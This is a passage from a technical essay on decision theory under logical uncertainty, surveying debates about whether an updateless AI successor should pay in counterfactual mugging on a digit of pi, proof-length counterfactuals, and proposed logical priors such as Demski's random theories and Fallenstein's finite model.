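Dai drew a distinction that makes the game well defined, though it has a drawback. Omega might be asking what the agent would do if the digit were even, or what it would do if someone told it that the digit is even. The second question has an objective answer, since Omega can run the agent's code on that message and observe what it does. Even if the message is false, receiving it involves no contradiction. The same holds for the ordinary coin, where Omega runs the agent on the input "the coin landed tails".

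A later forum post, *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, adopts this reading. It argues that perfect predictors cause the same problem without any mathematics. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a standard puzzle, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. If the prediction is never wrong, someone who wouldn't pay never gets to town, so there seems to be no fact about what that person would do there. But we can still ask how the person would respond to an input that represents being in town. This reading fits UDT well because UDT already describes agents as mappings from inputs to outputs.

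But the two readings give different games for a successor that can compute the digit. The table below gives the value, at even odds, of each of the four rules the builder could write into its successor. In the middle column, Omega changes the result of the successor's calculation to "even". In the right-hand column, Omega only sends the message.

| Rule | Omega edits the calculation | Omega only sends a message |
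|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Compute the digit, pay only if it is even | $4,950 | −$50 |
| Compute the digit, pay only if it is odd | $0 | $5,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The difference arises because, if the digit is odd, a simulated successor that checks the digit finds that the message "digit N is even" is false. A successor that pays only when the message is false collects the $10,000 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even. The builder and successor no longer conflict, because both want the successor to refuse a real request. So Dai's second question gives a clear version of the game for agents that can't check the digit, but it doesn't reproduce the original problem for agents that can. To reproduce it for them, Omega has to predict what the successor would do if its own calculation came out even.

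### Preferring the shorter proof

Slepnev thought he had found a rule for making that prediction. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had pointed out that Omega can examine separately the function that computes the digit and the function that decides whether to pay. This led Slepnev to compare the lengths of proofs. A false premise implies both "the agent pays" and "the agent doesn't pay", but one implication may have a much shorter proof than the other. Under his rule, Omega should believe that one.

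Suppose digit N is odd and the successor's code tells it to pay if the digit is even. To prove that an even digit implies payment, we assume that the digit is even, so the successor's test succeeds and it pays. This takes a few lines, plus a general proof that the successor's program for computing digits works. To prove that an even digit implies refusal, we have to calculate digit N, show that it is odd, and derive refusal from the contradiction with the premise, since a contradiction implies anything. That proof is about as long as the calculation. The first proof is shorter, so Omega concludes that the successor would have paid.

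A reply in the thread objected that this makes the outcome depend on how hard the digit's parity is to prove. If the parity of digit N had a very short proof, Omega could derive that the agent pays and that it refuses about equally fast, so the rule would not clearly settle the case. The reply saw no reason for the agent to lose the prize over that. One answer was that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent, which would exclude a coin such as "1 is not equal to 1".

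That works for easy sentences but can fail when a short proof is very hard to find. The builder might know nothing about a digit whose parity takes ten lines to prove, and it would still want its successor to pay. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* gives a historical example. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently about sets without noticing that their axioms led quickly to a contradiction. Proof length doesn't measure that kind of ignorance. Another suggestion in the thread was to let each agent use the theorems it already knows as axioms, without adding to proof length, so that different agents would get different counterfactuals. This would bring the rule closer to what an agent knows, but Omega would then have to decide whose knowledge to use.

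Scott Garrabrant later conjectured that the much shorter proof identifies the real consequence in general. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two options. Option 2 is worth 5. Option 1 is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes option 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes option 2. Since PA is consistent, one would expect option 1 to yield 10. But PA proves that it yields 0:

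1. Suppose the agent takes option 1. Then PA proves that option 1 yields 10.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes option 1, and therefore that the agent gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem PA is then inconsistent, so option 1 yields 0.

PA has no proof that option 1 yields 10, so the rule picks the wrong answer. If the agent looks only at proofs up to some length, PA can prove both answers, but the wrong one has the shorter proof. The first step is at fault because it reasons backwards from the agent's action to its cause. In causal reasoning, we cut the links between an event and its causes before asking what would follow, but the post finds no good equivalent for logic.

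The counterexample doesn't directly refute Slepnev's use of the rule, because Omega's question goes in the other direction, from digit N to a successor that reads it. It does show that proof length can't be a general definition of what would have happened. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by adding the consistency of PA to the premises, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built a variant of logical induction on proof length. This variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds but has to replace probabilities with a more general kind of weight.

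### How much the odd case should count

One can also remove Omega from the problem. A commenter on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* proposed returning to the card game that Demski and Garrabrant treat as equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging. In the commenter's version, a pseudorandom generator that neither player can predict deals the card. Bob then only has to reason about Alice's strategy, and we don't need to know how he imagines an impossible world.

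This removes the trouble with prediction, but Alice still has to decide how much weight to give the other card. Let the card be High if digit N is odd and Low if it is even, and suppose Alice computes the digit and learns that her card is Low. Hiding always costs her 25 cents, while a policy of showing Low cards costs her a dollar if the card is High. If she gives High a weight of q, that policy costs q dollars on average, so she should hide the card only if q is above one quarter. If she counts only the case she has proved, q is 0 and she shows the card.

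Garrabrant used a different number to separate the question of weight from the question of counterfactuals. The number is 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), or 2^65536, and the agent knows that its first digit is 2. Omega shows the agent Omega's source code, which calculates the first digit. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega predicts what the agent would do if the digit were even, and pays $9 if the agent would have handed over the $10.

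The agent begins with the actual world, where paying gives −$10 and refusing gives $0. It then imagines that the digit is odd. It can't simply rely on Omega's code for this case, because Omega might not exist if the digit were odd, and then the agent would have no reason to pay. Suppose the agent finds that Omega does exist there and runs the same code. In that world, Omega has to imagine that the digit is even. Suppose the two counterfactuals cancel, so that Omega is considering the agent's actual situation. Omega then predicts correctly, and in the odd world the agent gets $9 if it is a payer and $0 if it isn't.

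The agent has now used between four and six counterfactuals, by Garrabrant's count, and still doesn't know whether to pay. It knows the payoffs in both worlds but not how much weight to give each world. It can't learn the weights from inside either world, because the digit is certainly even in one and certainly odd in the other. So it needs one more counterfactual, in which it imagines not knowing the digit and asks what probability it would then give to the digit being even.

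Garrabrant takes the answer from Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit occurs in many collections of numbers that range over many sizes. The law gives the digit d a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so small digits are more common. For 2, 4, 6 and 8 the probabilities add up to 39.11%, which leaves 60.89% for an odd digit. Paying is therefore worth

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 ≈ $1.57,

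and the agent should pay. At even odds the same policy would be worth 0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $10 = −$0.50, and the agent should refuse. The worlds, the payoffs and Omega's prediction are the same in both calculations.

Even the Benford figure depends on how much the agent imagines itself not knowing. Anyone with a pocket calculator can multiply 65,536 by the logarithm of 2, get about 19,728.30, and see from the decimal part that the number begins with a 2. With a complete theory of counterfactuals, the successor could work out exactly what Omega would do if digit N were odd. But the theory would not include the builder's weight of one half for that case, so the builder would still have to supply the prior.

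## Should the successor still pay once it has computed the digit?

People who have worked on this question disagree about whether the successor should pay once it has a proof of E and can see that its $100 buys nothing. At least one has argued for both answers. Nobody disputes the builder's calculation that, before anyone computes digit N, a successor that pays is worth $4,950.

### Doing what the builder would have wanted

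Slepnev argues that an agent willing to bet on digits of pi would write a successor that pays, so it should also pay when its own turn comes. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski accepts this conclusion and proposes to "bite the bullet" by making agents updateless about mathematical uncertainty as well as uncertainty about coins. He reasons that paying has the highest expected value for an agent that doesn't yet know the digit, so it seems to be the only behaviour such an agent would keep after thinking it over.

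This is a good reason to write a successor that pays, but it is less clear that it gives the successor itself a reason to pay. According to a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a logical prior is very likely the right answer if we want to know what kind of AI to write, but Dai was asking which decision theory he should follow himself, which is much harder. Someone who already knows the digit can agree that their earlier self would have liked to commit them to paying, and still ask why that matters now.

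The appeal to consistency also assumes that a UDT agent would leave its own decision procedure alone. Demski knows of no theorem showing this (*In defense of open minded UDT*, 2024). One reader thought it was probably false, because an early decision about a later act can be correlated with different things than the act itself. A programmer's choice about how to write a first AI is probably correlated with the choices of other humans. If that AI becomes a superintelligence and faces the same choice a thousand years later, its decision is probably correlated with those of other superintelligences. The programmer might not want the AI to act on correlations that the programmer doesn't share.

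Demski answered that any such theorem has to assume that the environment responds only to what an agent does, not to how it decides. Counterfactual Mugging satisfies this assumption, since Omega responds only to whether the successor would hand over $100. So the objection doesn't affect the builder's choice in this game, but it does weaken the claim that a consistent agent must be updateless about everything.

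### The successor might be Omega's simulation

Demski gives another argument for paying, which he recalls hearing from Garrabrant. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the successor and forcing the copy's calculation to return "even". The copy and the real successor then have the same experience. The real successor would rather keep its $100, but the copy would rather pay, because its payment loses no real money and wins $10,000 for the real successor. The successor can't find out which one it is by checking the proof again, because the copy would find its false proof just as convincing.

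It is tempting to finish the argument by estimating the chance of being the copy. Garrabrant's version, as Demski reports it, warns against this, and a small change to the game shows why. Let the prize be only $50, and let Omega run ten copies if the digit is odd. The builder values paying at

0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $100 = −$25,

so it wants a successor that refuses. But a successor that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the ten copies or the one real agent would calculate

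10/11 × $50 − 1/11 × $100 ≈ $36,

and pay. It has counted a single prize ten times. Choosing a policy from the builder's point of view avoids the mistake, because the policy wins the prize once however many copies Omega runs.

Like Dai's earlier suggestion about edited source code, the argument works only if the successor takes seriously the possibility that the digit is odd. Garrabrant's version adds a reason for doubt, because the successor knows E only through its own reasoning, which someone else may control. A comment on *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* gives a more ordinary reason. An AI with faulty hardware has to be able to consider that its mathematical inferences are wrong. But in the $10,000 game the successor needs to give an odd digit a weight above 1 in 101, and a decent computer makes errors far less often than that.

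Demski asks how much the argument depends on the details of Omega's method, and it seems to depend on them a lot. Omega might prove from the successor's code that it pays, without simulating it. In Dai's problem about the paperclip and staple maximizers, nobody has to simulate anyone either. A successor that pays only because it might be a simulation would refuse in such cases, even though the builder still has the same reasons for wanting it to pay.

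### What a proof tells an agent

Nesov gives the main argument for refusing, which is that an agent learns from a coin toss which of several possibilities it is in, but learns from a mathematical fact which possibilities exist. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* expands on this by comparing boxes with calculators. An agent that opens a box and finds it empty learns that it is in one of the worlds where the box is empty, and it can still care about the other worlds, where the box is full. But if a working calculator shows that digit N is even, every working calculator in every world shows the same thing.

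UDT was designed for cases like the boxes, where the collection of worlds is fixed and an observation tells the agent only which part of its strategy to carry out. The proof of E instead changes what the agent believes about the whole collection, and so changes the value of every strategy. As a result, paying looks good before the proof and bad after it. The comment says that it has no rule for weighing these two points of view against each other, only that refusing seems to be the answer in this puzzle.

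Another reader objected that one kind of uncertainty can easily be turned into the other. Suppose a safe contains some ordinary fact about the world, and the combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. An agent that can't solve the problem is ignorant of the combination and the contents in the same way. The respondent answered that this shows only that logical uncertainty resembles uncertainty about what the worlds contain, while UDT needs it to resemble uncertainty about which world the agent is in. But the respondent also conceded that there is no clear dividing line, and that an agent's prior determines which observations work like calculators and which like boxes. This concession matters because an agent that pays for coins and refuses for digits needs some way to tell them apart. If its prior decides, a builder can choose a prior that treats digit N as a box.

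According to another comment on the same post, a prior over mathematical sentences is a type error, because sentences only describe things and an agent should care about the things themselves. If E is true, "digit N is odd" describes nothing, so it gives the successor nothing to care about. Someone who favours paying can reply that the weights record what the builder didn't know, and that the builder cares only about real money but couldn't tell which of the two cases was real.

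Nesov didn't stick to his argument. In the 2009 comments on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, he leaned towards paying. He wrote that if what "could" happen is whatever an agent considers when deciding, then mathematical truths could go either way. In the 2012 thread on Dai's problem, he moved from refusing to being unsure.

At one point Nesov imagined four players in Dai's game instead of two. Two are the maximizers that exist, one in control of a universe and one not. The other two are the maximizers that would have existed if the digit had been different. The second pair can prove that they are impossible, but Nesov thought that this needn't stop them reasoning. He compared them to PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, even though it proves that its own axioms lead to a contradiction. All four players could set aside the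 digit and the question of who is in control, agree on a plan, and then put those facts back in to see what each should do. That would again make the swap possible. Nesov admitted that he was confused, and the person who replied was in a similar state.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* makes a better case for refusing, because there the refuser sometimes collects the prize. It considers an agent whose beliefs come from a universal inductor, a relative of the logical inductor. In the limit of unlimited computation, the agent is practically certain of the true digit when it chooses its policy. In terms of digit N, it then reasons as follows:

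- If the digit is odd, the agent will almost certainly never see an even digit there. Promising to pay if it does costs next to nothing and wins $10,000.
- If the digit is even, the same promise costs $100 and wins nothing, so the agent refuses.

The post calls this the best outcome, since the agent wastes no money on unreal worlds and still gets paid in the real one. Before the digit is known, such an agent has an expected value of $5,000, the same as the successor that pays only when Omega's message is false.

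The bluff works only if Omega sends a message and leaves the agent's knowledge of the digit alone. If Omega instead makes the agent's own reasoning conclude that the digit is even and lets it choose its policy on that basis, the agent refuses to pay and forfeits the $10,000. Its value to the builder falls from $5,000 to zero.

### How much ignorance to keep

An agent that pays has to decide how much to pretend not to know. Refusing has the advantage of avoiding this pretense. Dai raised the issue in 2009 when he asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, or with 0. All three numbers are even, and a capable agent can check each one. Dai's 2012 problem raises the same worry about the first digit of pi and about 1 + 1 = 2.

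The reply that the ignorance should cover only what the programmers didn't know handles these examples, since no programmer would have bet that 0 is odd. It works less well when there are several builders. Suppose a human programmer writes the builder, the builder writes the successor, and Omega uses a digit that the builder knows and the programmer doesn't. The builder wants a successor that refuses to pay, but the programmer would have wanted every machine in the line to pay. If the builder accepts Slepnev's argument, it should set aside its own knowledge and do what the programmer would have wanted.

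For an AI, the relevant ignorance goes back to the first programmer, but a person has no such starting point. Everyone who knows the first digit of pi was once a child who didn't, and nobody thinks an adult should honour every bet that child would have accepted. This is one reason the question of what successor to write has a clearer answer than the question of what to do.

Even for an AI, the starting date is somewhat arbitrary. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* worried that two UDT agents might fail to coordinate only because their makers had fixed their preferences at different moments. For example, if one programmer looked up digit N the day before finishing the code, their AI would refuse to pay, while an otherwise identical AI would pay. Another reader asked whether preferences fixed at one moment are already consistent over time. They are, in the sense that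 neither AI will later regret its prior, but a programmer can't use consistency to choose the moment.

### One digit or many

Nesov objected that counting many digits, about half of which favour the payer, brings in other games. The commenter who raised the point admitted that assuming a whole population of Omegas is cheating, but suggested that thought experiments are supposed to tell us about more than one case. We might ask which decision theory would do well on problems like this one.

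Nesov answered that the theory that keeps the universe does well in these games, because it gets everything available in each one, and that sharing out the prizes of all the games at once is a different problem. If we mean that problem, we should put it in the description, and then an agent that decides correctly in the single game will also decide correctly in the larger one. The commenter agreed. So the many-digits argument can show that paying wins money when the other games are real, but it doesn't give the successor a reason to pay in a game that stands alone.

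Another reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that the other games are real, because in a very large universe other agents are presumably playing Dai's game with the roles reversed. A paperclip maximizer that gives up its universe can then expect staple maximizers elsewhere to produce paperclips in return. This argument doesn't involve logical uncertainty. The reader also gave a case where it fails. If the agent wants pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd, its goal depends on the same fact that decides the game, so it is no longer obvious that games elsewhere offer a matching trade with the parities reversed.

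How Omega chooses its question matters for the same reason. Suppose Omega tosses an ordinary coin to decide whether to ask for money if the digit is even or if it is odd, and the agent can verify this. One commenter would then pay even if the digit were as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, since no Omega could use the arrangement to pump money out of an agent. But the agent now pays for the sake of a case in which the coin fell the other way and the digit was the same, so Nesov could accept this without giving any value to an odd digit N.

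### When paying wins whatever the digit is

The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is meant to let an agent that pays receive the reward without adding other games. Omega tells the agent the parity of digit N and asks for $100 whether the digit is even or odd. Omega then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid when told the opposite parity.

| What the agent does | Digit N is even | Digit N is odd |
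|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pays | $0 | $0 |
| Pays only if told "odd" | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Pays only if told "even" | −$100 | $10,000 |

An agent that considers only its current situation never pays, because handing over $100 brings it nothing, whichever parity it hears. It ends up with $0, while an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900. E is true, and these are the amounts the agents have in the actual world, so the comparison doesn't rely on an impossible one. This is a problem for the view that an agent can ignore whatever it has ruled out, because here its response to a false parity determines how much actual money it gets.

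It doesn't follow that the successor should pay in the original game. An agent could pay in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma because it expects to respond to "even" and "odd" in the same way, and so takes its own payment as good evidence that Omega owes it $10,000. Such an agent cares only about money it will really receive, so it would refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging when E is true, because paying would bring it nothing.

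The table also shows that an agent that already knows the digit is even would do best to pay only if told "odd". So the game gives the successor a reason to care about Omega's prediction, but no reason to care how much winning would be worth if digit N were odd.

### The cost of a fixed prior

A successor that pays because of its prior has to trust that prior. An updateless successor can still learn. For example, its policy can require it to compute digit N before accepting a straight bet. But the prior determines which information may affect which decisions, and if the prior is bad, later knowledge can't correct it unless the policy already allowed for that.

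This can do harm when agents bargain. Suppose two AIs must each choose whether to insist on their demands or yield. An agent that insists while the other yields gains 1, and the other loses 1. If both insist, each loses 10, and if both yield, nothing happens. Let p be an agent's probability that the other yields. Insisting is worth p − 10(1 − p) and yielding is worth −(1 − p), so insisting is better if p is above 0.9. If both agents start out 95% sure that the other will yield, both will commit to insisting and each will lose 10.

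Either agent could have avoided this by working out what the other would do. But an agent that always gives way when it finds that the other insists is easy to exploit, so an agent may prefer to commit before it has thought too much. By committing early, it declines to use a conclusion reached by reasoning, just as the successor declines to use its proof of E.

Demski, who had argued for paying in 2016, discusses the problem of bad priors in *In defense of open minded UDT*. In his first example, Omega asks for $100 every week, forever, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. Nothing changes for UDT from one week to the next, so the agent pays forever. Demski expects most people to have doubts by the hundredth week, and more doubts if Omega uses a digit of pi instead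 of a coin.

Several readers had none. One thought this was no different from a single game paid in instalments. Another would happily pay for the fifty years they expected to live. At $100 a week, that comes to $260,000, against a possible $26 million. Demski conceded that the example mainly appeals to people who already agree with him, and relied more on another example.

In that example, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will find itself on Lizard World instead of Earth. The lizards there value updating for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, a UDT agent will refuse Omega even when it can see that it is on Earth. A lower probability of Lizard World raises the required reward, to about $5 billion at one in a million. An agent that updates can ignore the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth,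 but an updateless agent has to keep taking them into account, and a prior broad enough to learn from will contain a great many worlds of this kind.

One reader replied that for every world that rewards refusing, there might be another that punishes it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the danger, but he didn't expect all the rewards and punishments to cancel out.

Slepnev raised a different objection, which was that ordinary UDT already learns when it should. Suppose one envelope holds $100, another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. A UDT agent with enough time will do the calculation and open the right envelope. Demski answered with an AI that doesn't know whether it ought to value rainbows or puppies, and gives each a probability of one half. Filling its universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and filling it with puppies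 is worth 90 if puppies are. The AI will be able to find out which is right. If each hypothesis cares only about the universe in which it is true, the AI does best to find out and act accordingly:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95,

while always making rainbows is worth only 50. But a hypothesis can also place value on what happens in the other universe. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours. If both hypotheses value the two universes equally, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, finding out is still worth 95, and the AI makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter.

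Paying Omega has the same structure, since the agent gives up something in the actual case for the sake of another case. The builder would welcome this with digit N but be horrified by it with the puppies. Demski therefore supposes that we have narrowed our own prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. We would want the AI to find out which candidate was right and drop the other, rather than keep compromising between them. In his view, a prior can give an agent a reason to act that is not a good one.

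One rule Demski considers lets the agent's prior catch up slowly. In week t, the agent applies UDT using its beliefs from an earlier time, which keeps moving forward. If it uses its beliefs from week t/100, rounded down, it pays Omega for 99 weeks and then stops, because its prior now includes how the coin landed. Demski doesn't claim that this is the right rule. For a digit of pi, a reader suggested that the agent might stop paying on the day it would have discovered the digit by itself if Omega had never come.

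He also considers treating the two outcomes as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega comes five times and the agent has $500. The agent maximizes the product of the amounts of money it ends up with in the two cases, rather than its expected money.

| Times the agent pays | Money if it is asked to pay | Money if it wins the prize | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
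| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

Paying twice is best, whereas an agent that maximizes expected money would pay all five times and might be left with nothing. Demski admits that the bargain needs further justification, because the agent in the case where it gets the prize has nothing to offer the agent in the case where it pays.

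Open-minded UDT originally meant something narrower than either rule. According to a comment by one of the people who formulated it, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered, or when it thinks further about how to set priors. On this definition the successor should probably still pay. The builder had already considered that digit N could be even or odd, so the proof of E reveals no new possibility. The successor could revise the prior and refuse if it discovered that Omega searches for false sentences before making its offers, and the builder had never thought of this.

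Another reader doubted that any such scheme can work in general, since an agent can't know beforehand which revisions are safe. Some Omega might punish exactly those agents that revise. The reader argued that in any particular decision, an agent either uses what it has learned or keeps the advantage of not using it. Demski saw no conflict between this and his reply that an agent facing many offers can get part of both benefits by accepting some and refusing others.

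A single visit from Omega leaves little room for such a compromise. The successor could pay with some probability r, and if Omega scales the prize to match, the builder values this at r × $4,950. The builder would set r to 1, and a successor that counts only what it has proved would set it to 0.

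## Why do standard probabilities over sentences not give the prior that is needed?

The builder wants to hand down a prior that gives "digit N is odd" a probability of about one half, whatever the successor proves later. Two papers from 2012 constructed priors over all the sentences of a formal language, designed not to rule anything out too early. However, both priors rule out an odd digit N as soon as the axioms of arithmetic are added, so neither is what the builder needs.

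### Priors that exclude only contradictions

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a prior that could learn from experience. No evidence can raise a probability of 0, so they ask for a "non-dogmatic" prior, which gives a positive probability to every sentence that could be true. Their introduction explains this as leaving a small chance to anything not proven false. Taken literally, that would suit the builder, which has no proof of E. But their definitions require a positive probability only for sentences that have a model, and a sentence that contradicts the axioms has none, even if nobody will ever find the contradiction.

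Their construction starts with a list of all the sentences that have a suitable model. For the i-th sentence, they pick one model in which it is true and give that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights ½, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true, so every sentence on the list gets a positive probability from its own model. If all the models obey PA, digit N is not odd in any of them.

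Models that would prevent the agent from generalizing are not "suitable". Hutter and colleagues describe a model with extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which a property B holds for every ordinary number but fails for one of the extra ones. An agent certain of this model would expect B to hold for any number it could name, yet be certain that B doesn't hold for all numbers. They prove that an agent can learn general laws from their instances if and only if it excludes such models and gives nonzero probability to every sentence that is true in one of the remaining models.

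Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, builds theories at random instead. A simple grammar produces one random sentence after another. The process adds each sentence to a growing theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there, and it never stops. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually gets into the theory. Demski proves that these probabilities are coherent. If the process starts with PA's axioms, the proof works like this for digit N:

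1. "Digit N is odd" contradicts the axioms, so the process rejects it every time the grammar produces it. Its probability is 0.
2. "Digit N is even" follows from the axioms, so it can't contradict anything in the theory. The grammar has the same positive chance of producing it on each draw, so it gets in sooner or later with probability 1.

By contrast, PA neither proves nor disproves "PA is consistent". Whichever comes up first, that sentence or its negation, excludes the other, and each has a positive chance of being included.

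One might try to avoid the problem by leaving out PA. In pure logic, the signs for addition and multiplication have no fixed meaning, so "digit N is odd" has models and both priors give it a positive probability. But the calculation of digit N uses only finitely many axioms. Let R be the sentence that all of these axioms hold. Logic alone shows that R implies E, so

P(R and not-E) = 0.

In every case where the digit is odd, one of the rules the successor uses to calculate digits fails. The successor might need the same rule to work out what its own program or Omega's does.

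In workshop notes that discuss both priors, Hahn says an open-minded prior should give a sentence of length ℓ a probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless coherence forces it to be 0. Coherence forces the probability of "digit N is odd" to be 0. Even without this exception, the guarantee would be too weak for the $10,000 game, because at length seven it is already 1/128, less than the 1/101 that the successor needs.

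Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so neither prior can be used exactly as defined. Demski approximates his with a program that builds random theories, spends time t looking for contradictions in each, and counts how many contain a given sentence and how many contain its negation. Both counts start at 1, so the first estimate for any sentence is one half. The program increases t after each theory. While t is too short to find the proof of E, the estimate for E depends on how well E fits the evidence, as it would for a sentence that has no proof.

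So the early estimates reflect much the same ignorance as the builder's. But as t grows, the estimate for E approaches 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that several proposals converge in this way to probabilities that assume complete knowledge of logic. This gives little guidance on what the probabilities should be at any finite time, which is what matters to the builder.

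### One half for every sentence

We could instead give up coherence and toss a separate fair coin for every sentence. This gives "digit N is odd" the builder's probability, but it also makes what the successor receives independent of what it does.

To compare policies, the successor needs the chances of winning $10,000, losing $100 and getting nothing, first if it pays and then if it refuses. With separate coins, each of these outcomes has a probability of one half whatever the successor does. The value of paying is therefore

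½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $4,950,

which happens to be the right answer. But the value of refusing is also $4,950, because nothing connects the sentence "the successor refuses" with the sentences about money. (The three probabilities also add up to 1.5, although only one of the outcomes can happen.)

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* shows that if a model of belief includes worlds where any combination of sentences can be true, the only constraint left is that each probability lies between 0 and 1. E and its negation can both be true in some of these worlds and both fail to be true in others, so their probabilities can add up to more or less than 1.

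The same problem came up in a forum discussion, where one reader had drawn the game as a diagram with even odds on the digit. Another replied that one of the two branches was inconsistent, and asked how we know that calculating the digit by a second method in that branch would give the same result "rather than blow up the calculator". A useful prior therefore has to be uncertain about the digit without being uncertain about everything else.

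### Impossible possible worlds

Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a scale with possible worlds as the weights. An observation removes some of the weights. For the successor's prior to leave E open, some of the weights must be worlds where E is false, but E is true in every logically possible world.

An impossible possible world is one that seems possible to a reasoner who hasn't noticed the contradiction in it. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) explains that, in the version Veikko Rantala proposed in 1982, each sentence gets its truth value individually. If we allow every combination of truth values and weight them all equally, we are again tossing a coin for each sentence, so we have to decide which combinations to exclude.

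Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, suggests that a reasoner assign probabilities only to a finite set of sentences that it can consider. Its probabilities have to respect a deduction only if every step is in this set. Gaifman's example is Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. A proof in 1903 showed that it isn't. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes, the mistake implied that 0 = 1, but he had no short way to see this.

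The builder could use such a set for digit N, including E, its negation, Omega's rules and a few facts about the successor's program, but leaving out the many intermediate steps of the calculation. The set would not contain a complete proof of E, so the builder could assign E a probability of one half. Omega's rules would still connect paying with winning $10,000 if the digit is odd. But adding the missing steps to the set would force E to have probability 1.

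### Fallenstein's finite model

Benja Fallenstein, later Soares's co-author, proposed a specific prior of this kind in 2012. She had been trying to model an AI that rewrites itself. The best-specified decision theories of the time searched for a proof of how much each option was worth, and failed if they couldn't find one. She wanted to replace these proofs with expected values, and credited Gaifman's paper with the idea.

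Her prior depends on two large numbers, a length bound L and a cutoff K:

1. Take all the sentences in the language of PA that are shorter than L symbols.
2. Let a world be any assignment of "true" or "false" to these sentences. Each world can be written as one very long sentence, which asserts everything that is true in the world and denies everything that is false.
3. Go through the first K theorems of PA, and remove every world whose long sentence one of these theorems denies.
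4. Give the remaining worlds equal weight. The probability of a sentence is the fraction of these worlds in which it is true.

Everything here is finite, so a program can in principle calculate the probabilities, but Fallenstein chose extremely large numbers. Her L is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion threes high, and her K is vastly larger.

The cutoff moves the prior between the two extremes. If K is 0, no worlds are removed and every sentence has probability one half. If L stays fixed and K becomes large enough, only worlds consistent with PA remain, and every theorem shorter than L has probability 1.

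As a small example of the in-between case, suppose there are only two sentences, A and B, and both are theorems. The proof of A→B comes before the cutoff, but the proof of A comes after it.

| A | B | After the proof of A→B | After the proof of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Remains | Remains |
| True | False | Removed | Removed |
| False | True | Remains | Removed |
| False | False | Remains | Removed |

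Three of the four assignments remain after the proof of A→B. A is true in one of them, so P(A) = 1/3, even though A is a theorem. B is true in two of them, so P(B) = 2/3. If we raise the cutoff to include the proof of A, only the assignment where A and B are both true remains, and both probabilities become 1.

It is odd that P(A) is one third and not one half, since the agent has found no evidence against A. It has only noticed that A has a consequence. This could matter a lot in the $10,000 game. Suppose early theorems show that "digit N is odd" implies each of k other sentences, and that nothing else connects these sentences. If the digit is odd, all k of them must be true, which leaves one assignment. If the digit is even, each can be true or false, which leaves 2^k assignments. So

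P(digit N is odd) = 1/(2^k + 1).

With seven such consequences, this probability is 1/129, and the successor refuses to pay. If "digit N is even" also has j separate consequences, the probability becomes 1/(1 + 2^(k − j)), which is one half only when j = k. Equal weights on worlds therefore don't generally give equal weights to an odd and an even digit.

A reader suspected a different bias. Long sentences whose parts are joined by "or" are easier to make true than short ones, so perhaps worlds where they are true should get more weight. Fallenstein accepted that there might be some systematic bias. She had chosen equal weights for lack of a better idea, mainly to have something concrete to prove theorems about, and she considered her definition of the worlds more promising than the weights.

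That definition also avoids a general objection to combining impossible worlds with probabilities. Elliott (2019) argues in *Impossible worlds and partial belief* that, under weak assumptions, most propositions that can be built from possible and impossible worlds are in an important sense inexpressible. But Fallenstein's model has only finitely many worlds, and each corresponds to a sentence, so we can express any set of worlds by joining their sentences with "or".

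### How her agent makes decisions

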